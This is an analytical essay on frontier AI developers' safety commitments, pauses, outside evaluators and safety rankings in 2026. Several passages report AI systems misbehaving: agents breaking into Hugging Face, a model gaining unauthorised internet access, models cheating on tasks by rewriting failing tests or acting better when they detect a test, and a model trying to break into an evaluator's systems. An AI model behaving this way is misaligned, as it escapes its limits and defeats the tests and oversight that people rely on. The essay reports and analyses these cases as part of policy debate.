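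The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge later, but he objects that people had relied on the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. When a critic complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the limits clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them.

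Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new policy but agrees with much of the complaint. He wrote that the company's early text and many of its staff had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including on his part.

Someone who read only the 2023 policy had good reason to expect a pause, because its exception covered almost nothing but emergencies. A careful reader of the 2024 version had less reason to expect one, because Anthropic had by then reserved the right to respond to less careful rivals. That version still required a rival to reach a threshold first. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold before anyone else does.

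Mowshowitz also uses one of Karnofsky's arguments against him. Karnofsky thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, a company that abandons a demanding commitment makes it harder to pass a law requiring the same thing. The best reply is that no company had ever carried out the long pause, so lawmakers had only a promise to copy. Mowshowitz advises treating the new policy as a statement of what Anthropic intends to do rather than a commitment. That seems right for any policy that a company can rewrite by itself.

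### How every developer can point to the others

Kaplan defended the change by saying it made no sense for Anthropic to stop if others were going ahead and it was "not actually contributing any additional risk". This argument from marginal risk can be accurate for each company, yet disaster can still follow if they all act on it.

Suppose five companies each sell a model that would give a terrorist a 10% chance of making a working weapon, and the terrorist needs only one of them. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, and the chance is still 10%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its model adds no marginal risk, but if all five withdrew their models, the chance would fall to zero.

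Small increases in risk can build up in a similar way. Suppose each company lets itself loosen its safeguards as long as this raises the overall risk by no more than a tenth, which it considers negligible. The next company measures from the higher level and does the same. After eight increases of a tenth, the risk has more than doubled.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer produces a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that such a system exists, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause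 may change.

That final condition improves on Anthropic's 2024 exception, which set no such minimum. If every company kept to it, none could become the new least careful one, and the build-up in the example above would stop. But it would still allow four careful companies to lower their safeguards almost to the level of a reckless fifth. The 2024 exception was stronger in another way, because it required Anthropic to lobby for regulation if it lowered its safeguards.

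As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's policy used to start from a high safety standard that the company might lower if its rivals were careless. The current version starts from a lower standard, which the company will raise if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. A company that followed either rule perfectly might reach the same standard, but in practice doubts about what rivals are doing used to favour more safety and now favour less.

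Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the marginal-risk argument. It must say so when its models pose a serious risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when AI systems in general pose a high risk, it must also describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but other developers can still use it and cite Anthropic as one of the rivals that would continue if they stopped.

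### Stops that have actually happened

Anthropic first held back a model in the summer of 2022, before it had any policy on doing so. The company, then about 50 people, had finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it rather than release it. Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* (2024) estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was right but that it wasn't "totally clear-cut".

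Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, which it held back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The rest of the industry kept developing its models during those months, but Anthropic also gave Mythos to selected organisations, which could use the time to repair their software.

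OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times in response to its own models' behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains them without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the second pause, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

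At least one rival kept going during OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began and ten days after Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Anthropic must have prepared the launch well before the pause, so the timing doesn't show that it took advantage of OpenAI's trouble, but it didn't delay the release. The industry as a whole showed no sign of slowing. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground, since it was still roughly level with Anthropic in mid-November.

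On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive confirmed in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had taken several voluntary steps to slow itself down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* lists them. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay to pretraining, and that he would extend it if progress on safety and security was too slow.

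Some of what Anthropic is giving up is visible. It has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that more than 100 others will follow. The delay may also matter more than its length suggests, because if METR is right that the company is progressing twice as fast as a year ago, six weeks of progress now equals about twelve weeks then. The loss is probably smaller than that, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

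Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had little to do with the essay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post from Tech Trenches, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes.

The same post makes several stronger criticisms. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed a new model by more than a month. It also kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic alone decides which research counts as improving capabilities during the 14 days and when its safety work is good enough for training to begin.

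Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. Outside evaluators might eventually check the rest. Anthropic has begun letting some into its offices with access meant to be like an employee's, although Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they have had less than that so far.

In his essay, Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, although he considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Unlike the promises in the appendix, this one has no exception for rivals. But it depends entirely on what the company believes, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. The people who would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely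 also have more to lose from that conclusion than almost anyone else.

### Would a lone pause only change who is in front?

In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro's paper for Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, suggested a temporary slowdown. The paper is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors and so speed up progress. Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Clark and Favaro thought one company pausing alone would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would mainly change which company was in the lead. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

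Its own conduct five months later shows that this was too simple. A leading developer that pauses loses first place only if the pause outlasts its lead. If it is three months ahead and its rival doesn't speed up, a six-week pause halves the lead and a three-month pause ends it. Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies and the Chinese ones at six to twelve months at most, so a company that stopped for six weeks would be unlikely to give China the lead. David Sacks, who said that companies could slow down without anyone's permission, was right about pauses of this length. Version 3.0's argument that a careful developer would lose its influence is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one with a review date.

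The first Claude is the clearest case in Anthropic's favour. The company held it back, and OpenAI took the lead. But Anthropic was small and little known, and it didn't announce that it was giving up its chance to be first, so rivals couldn't respond to the sacrifice. The delay over Mythos was public, and it had a different result. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026) argues that the delay alarmed governments as well as costing Anthropic revenue. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a national AI safety institute. But the model's hacking skills were alarming in themselves, so it is impossible to say how much of the reaction was due to the delay.

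The post proposes a bigger test in which Anthropic would stop all capabilities work for three months, assign everyone to safety work, let outsiders verify this and ask the other companies to join in. Its author expects this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers might refuse, but the author doubts they could catch up in three months. One commenter replied that such a pause could be tried only once, couldn't be undone and had very little chance of spreading.

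Karnofsky is also doubtful. He thinks that in the present political climate, a company that paused and sounded the alarm would look deluded, its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people, and some of them would treat its absence as an opportunity. He also compares the race to a game in which the winning player can most credibly offer a draw, so a company that falls behind may lose its best chance of persuading the others to slow down. All this is plausible, but Karnofsky works for a company that would be at a disadvantage if it paused to test his prediction.

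A pause may be worthwhile only if it influences the other companies. Take the earlier example of a race with one decisive winner, in which a careful developer has a 30% chance of winning and a 5% risk of disaster if it does, while its rival has a 70% chance and a 20% risk. The total risk is 15.5%. If a pause lowers the careful developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and nothing else changes, the total rises to 17%, so Anthropic's worry is justified. Even if the pause made the careful developer's own AI perfectly safe, the total would be 16%, still higher than without the pause.

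But if the careful developer's own risk stays at 5%, the total returns to 15.5% once the rival's risk falls from 20% to about 18.1%. A pause would therefore do slightly more good than harm if it cut the rival's risk by a tenth, whether by example, by political pressure or through a discovery that the rival could copy. A pause that left the rival's risk at 20% would raise the total risk.

A lone pause achieves more if any developer's system could cause a disaster, whether or not it comes first. The developer that pauses removes its own share of the risk for as long as the pause lasts, and it matters less who is ahead. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, one that stopped completely would cut the total risk by nearly a fifth, even if the others ignored it. The others could cancel that benefit only by becoming more reckless, which they might do if they saw a chance to take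 its place. So the claim that a lone pause achieves little depends partly on the assumption that the winner alone will determine the outcome.

It is too early to know whether OpenAI or Google will respond to Anthropic's 14-day delay or use it to get ahead. The length of the delay gives a rough idea of how far Anthropic is willing to go without them. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and Anthropic is waiting about a sixth to a quarter of that time on its own.

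## Can a careful developer make its rivals more careful?

Anthropic's justification for joining the race depends on its effect on the other developers. Even a careful newcomer adds some risk, so it has to make its rivals slightly safer to offset that risk. Dario Amodei thinks Anthropic has done far more than that, through what he calls a *race to the top*, in which a careful and successful developer leads its rivals to adopt better safety practices.

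Amodei gave a full account of the idea in his November 2026 essay. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, so other companies can adopt them. Its good practices attract talented people, and the companies that lose those people start copying the practices. It also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public and governments oversee the industry.

Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In Alexander's lake example, this would be like the best workers refusing to join any farm without a filter, which might lead even an owner who cared nothing for the water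 to install one.

Amodei says a company at the front has more influence over its rivals, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As Anthropic becomes better placed to improve its rivals' habits, it also pushes them harder to catch up. Amodei doesn't mean that a good company should hurry to build safe AI before a bad one builds something worse.

### Methods, recruits and risk reports

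Safety methods do spread between developers. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers published a way to break down the activity inside a small language model into parts that people could understand. By the following summer, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both applied the same technique to their own larger models. Even in this case, credit is hard to assign, because a separate group had published much the same idea a few weeks earlier than Anthropic.

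A much more widely copied method has a mixed record. In 2017 Amodei and several colleagues, some of whom also ended up at Anthropic, published a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down, by training it on people's choices between two examples of its behaviour. Nearly every chatbot developer now uses some version of the technique, which also made language models useful enough to sell. Rivals therefore had a commercial reason to adopt it, so its spread is weak evidence that they would copy a method that made their products slower or more expensive.

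We have only Amodei's word for the effect of recruits, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. There is some independent evidence that staff elsewhere care about the same things. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of AI company employees who signed a public statement of the same name. By late July, 1,134 people had signed, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. More than half worked somewhere other than Anthropic, and their employers have a reason to keep them happy. But the statement came at least six weeks before Amodei's first essay on pacing. Staff may have been pushing several companies, including Anthropic, in the same direction, in which case Anthropic was partly a follower too.

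Rivals have been slower to copy Anthropic's risk reports. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. The reports can still improve oversight of Anthropic itself. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), outside evaluators checked the company's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed the evaluators an unredacted draft, but they still had to take many of its answers on trust, and they thought a determined developer could game such a review.

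METR's later finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, reached many more people. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it raised concern about self-improving AI, and some people in the field called for new regulation. But Anthropic had removed the details of what caused the speed-up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means openness has a limit, because some of the facts outsiders most need could also help rivals.

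### Eleven more safety frameworks

The usual example of the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one since Anthropic published the first, and many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. OpenAI followed within three months, in December 2023, when no law required it to.

Governments can explain much of the rest. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before an international summit on AI safety in Seoul. At the time of that summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next one, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month to meet the deadline. But the officials who arranged the Seoul promise could draw on the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had already written, so Anthropic may have influenced the later companies through governments.

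Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If they are right, Anthropic's most lasting influence on its rivals may be that the law now requires large developers to publish a framework.

The number of frameworks makes them look stronger than they are. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, decides whether its models have reached them, and can rewrite its framework. Obsolete reported in 2025 that the frameworks were entirely voluntary in the United States. A company that publishes one gives up very little until one of its models crosses a threshold just before launch.

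In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4. Two months later, OpenAI released an agent with the biological safeguards that its own framework required for a dangerous model, although it wasn't certain that the agent was dangerous. Such safeguards cost money and can get in the way of legitimate scientists. If OpenAI wrote its framework because of Anthropic's, this is probably the best example of Anthropic influencing a rival to adopt an expensive measure.

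Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. OpenAI added its exception for cases where rivals are less careful six months after Anthropic widened its own. OpenAI may have had the idea independently, since both companies faced the same problem. But if Anthropic's promises led its rivals to make theirs, those rivals will probably also notice when Anthropic weakens its own, as it did by dropping the pause pledge.

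### Did OpenAI match Anthropic's offer?

The timing is clearer in a more recent case. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let *embedded evaluators* into Anthropic. These are outside experts who work inside a company with ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. His promise didn't depend on anyone else doing the same, though he called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

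Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators.

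A week later Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, on terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It chose METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

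| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed questions, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records |
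| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not already approved |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI has not matched the offer. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main point of embedding evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that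 in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

The programme is a retreat from Altman's promise, according to three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly pledged far more.

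Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, so readers of its reports should at least be able to see the gaps. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and he would welcome them as a first step.

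Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. Only METR has the fullest access. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, but it needs the company's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic is paying for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

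It is unclear whether Anthropic caused OpenAI to act. OpenAI was already using outside testers, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), also from OpenAI, gave advice on how to run such tests. By September OpenAI also had to answer for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Then six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an agreement with the White House to conduct independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. OpenAI cited that agreement when it announced its programme, and Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. California sued OpenAI that same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

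Altman was very likely responding to Amodei, given his speed and choice of words. But the programme itself looks more like an extension of OpenAI's earlier testing, and political pressure would have encouraged it anyway.

### How distrust created new competitors

Anthropic isn't the first company whose founders meant it to be a more responsible alternative. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that he would rather someone other than Google got there first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* recounts that Amodei left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety. He and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk also fell out with OpenAI and started xAI in 2023. Each new company added a competitor to the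 race, though its founders may have been right to distrust the company they were reacting to.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk debate what to do, argues that Anthropic's founders were speeding up AI even before they left OpenAI. Much of the evidence comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with ten thousand advanced chips, he wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He hoped to get far enough ahead that OpenAI could take its time before releasing the result. In January 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic also published research, which competitors could read, on how predictably language models improve as they get larger and are trained with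 more data and computing power.

GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and researchers at Meta asked their bosses to do the same. But by Hao's account, Google's leaders declared an emergency only in response to ChatGPT, in late 2022, and Chinese companies and investors began funding giant models enthusiastically only after that. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and holds Amodei's circle responsible for most of the work that made it possible.

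The critic acknowledges that the post isn't a balanced analysis, and the estimate of a few years is hard to check. Google had invented the underlying technology and was already testing its own chatbots, so it might not have been far behind. Amodei had left OpenAI nearly two years before it released ChatGPT, and Anthropic had decided that summer to hold back its own chatbot, so it would be unfair to blame him for the release that set off the rush. But he defended GPT-3 by arguing that getting ahead would give more time for safety, and other companies learned from it what to build.

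The same history is strong evidence that AI developers copy what works for their competitors, which both the race to the top and the ordinary race depend on. After ChatGPT, Google merged its two AI laboratories and Meta committed enormous resources to catching up. So far, no rival has responded to a safety practice on a similar scale.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They end by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urging people to reject its attempt to gain power.

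*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. The Future of Life Institute publicised it in its own release, and its two leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed it. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The founder of the protest group PauseAI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

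The Future of Life Institute's release, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), makes a more detailed case. It cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic offered investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and the document Anthropic filed before selling its shares. In that filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 90% of its code and that the company might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of all the AI companies on self-improvement. The release also quotes the statement as calling for curbs on Anthropic's political influence, but that line doesn't appear in the statement's published text.

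Most of the evidence about self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which makes it hard to dispute. Mint reports that the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. A company that tells investors this cycle is an advantage and tells the public it is a grave danger should give both a convincing plan for controlling it.

Tegmark's ranking is harder to support. METR could measure how much Anthropic was speeding up because Anthropic let it in and gave it internal data. Outsiders have less evidence about companies that haven't allowed a similar review, so the most open company can easily look like the worst. OpenAI is certainly pursuing self-improvement too, and ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* describes Jakub Pachocki as the OpenAI executive in charge of it. The breadth of the coalition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because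 Verdon and the founder of PauseAI can both dislike Anthropic without agreeing on anything it should do differently.

Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei's essay 12 days later is a partial answer, whether or not he meant it as one. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but thinks its record supports the overall strategy, and he says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research on improving future ones is also a small restraint on what the signatories complained about.

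### Influence or coincidence?

When two companies adopt the same safety measure, one may be copying the other, or both may be reacting to the same accident, law or group of worried employees. The order in which they acted can't show which explanation is right. Stronger evidence of copying would be a rival adopting a measure that it had previously declined and that no government, customer or accident had pushed it to adopt.

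Comparing rivals would also help test whether recruits drive the race to the top. If they do, the companies that compete with Anthropic for researchers should copy it most. Naver, a South Korean internet company, hardly competes with Anthropic for staff but adopted a safety framework soon after the Seoul summit, so the summit is the better explanation in that case. Amodei could also provide much better evidence than he has. Anthropic could ask its recruits for permission to publish which companies they had turned down and over what practice, and outsiders could then check whether those companies changed anything.

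If several rivals weakened their frameworks in the year after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and those that paid Anthropic the least attention didn't, that would be especially good evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. Amodei hopes, however, that its influence will make them more careful.

On present evidence, rivals copy Anthropic most readily when they have to give up little. As ControlAI noted, Altman and Pachocki published a post on self-improving AI in June 2026, within about a week of Anthropic's warning on the subject, and neither company slowed down. OpenAI has to give up more for its embedded assessments, since they involve showing outsiders some of its secrets, and so they are narrower than the promise.

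Anthropic's rivals have not followed its lead on regulation. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) found that no laboratory had pushed harder for regulation, or for a federal regulator to screen advanced models before release. In the month that article appeared, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft in signing a letter in favour of open-weight models, but Anthropic did not sign. The Next Web quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who thought Anthropic's reluctance had more to do with protecting its business than with principle.

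OpenAI has also taken some expensive steps, but it halted training in August and September because its own models had misbehaved, not because Anthropic had set an example. OpenAI set an example itself on 22 November, when Pachocki published its internal figures for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lower figure generally means a more capable model. He proposed that all developers agree not to go below a common limit until they can better understand and monitor their systems. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were too urgent to wait. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported the proposal and found no sign that any other developer had agreed to it.

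## What does a customer change by choosing the least-bad developer?

In Amodei's race to the top, customers can also reward a careful developer by buying from it. This can make rivals more careful only if customers can tell which developer is the most careful. The benefit also has to outweigh any harm from the extra AI development their money pays for.

### Which developer is the least bad?

The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and company survey answers gathered by the institute. They graded each company against a fixed standard, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Each expert decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators, and the institute published the averages. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

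In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests AI models directly. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often a model cheats by passing the check on a task without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's models ranked first through fourth, and Anthropic's best two ranked fifth and sixth.

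| Developer | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, existential safety | How often one recent model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The Google figure is for one model and may not be typical of Google's other models. But someone who cared only about cheating would choose OpenAI, whose best model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's. Given a hundred chances to cheat, an agent would cheat about once at OpenAI's rate and four times at Anthropic's. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

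Google does best on another of the tracker's benchmarks, which hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to read. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers allowed up to 15 attempts got control of Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. But when the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried in July to trick four models into helping with weapons and cyberattacks, Google's was one of the two whose safeguards it broke cheaply. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood every attack, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

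These rankings disagree partly because the index mostly grades companies, including their policies and how much they publish, while the tracker grades their products. A company could be completely open about a model that cheats a lot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business buyers that the index doesn't certify how safely any particular model will perform.

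Both rankings have critics or weaknesses. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, the French developer that came last in the index, said the method didn't suit companies that release open models. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a secretive company will get a low grade even if its private safety work is good. The institute isn't neutral, but it's hard to accuse of favouring Anthropic, since its two leaders signed the statement against the company four months after the index came out.

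Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a reason for doubt when an OpenAI model comes first. A more technical reason is OpenAI's own finding, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever a task looks like a test could get an excellent score and still cheat its users.

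Britain's AI Security Institute had already found in the summer that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. One was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, and concluded that a developer's training methods matter a great deal. So it makes sense to compare developers on cheating, even if no single score can show which is best.

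### First place with a C+

None of the nine companies scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could escape human control. The experts called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". The overall score is close to a plain average of the six areas, so existential safety counts for only about a sixth of it. For a customer who most fears losing control of AI, Anthropic and OpenAI are tied, and both are far below an acceptable standard.

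Anthropic's lead over OpenAI has also grown without Anthropic's grade improving. Both had a C+ in the winter 2025 edition, then Anthropic kept its grade and OpenAI fell to a C. Customers who buy from whichever company ranks first give Anthropic no reason to raise its grade, since it could lose more than a third of a point and still come first.

A customer's choice also depends on which harms they care about. The experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in early 2026. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, puts the number of girls killed at around 120. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He added that any use of it in the strike wouldn't have broken the company's rules, because a human made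 the final decision. A customer who thinks a company shouldn't help choose military targets at all may not find this reassuring, however good Anthropic's research on controlling AI is.

### Where the money goes

A customer who chooses Anthropic anyway joins many others, whatever their reasons. Anthropic's *run rate*, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reported from a company filing that it had reached $81 billion by November. A subscriber who pays $20 a month provides about $1 in every $340 million of that.

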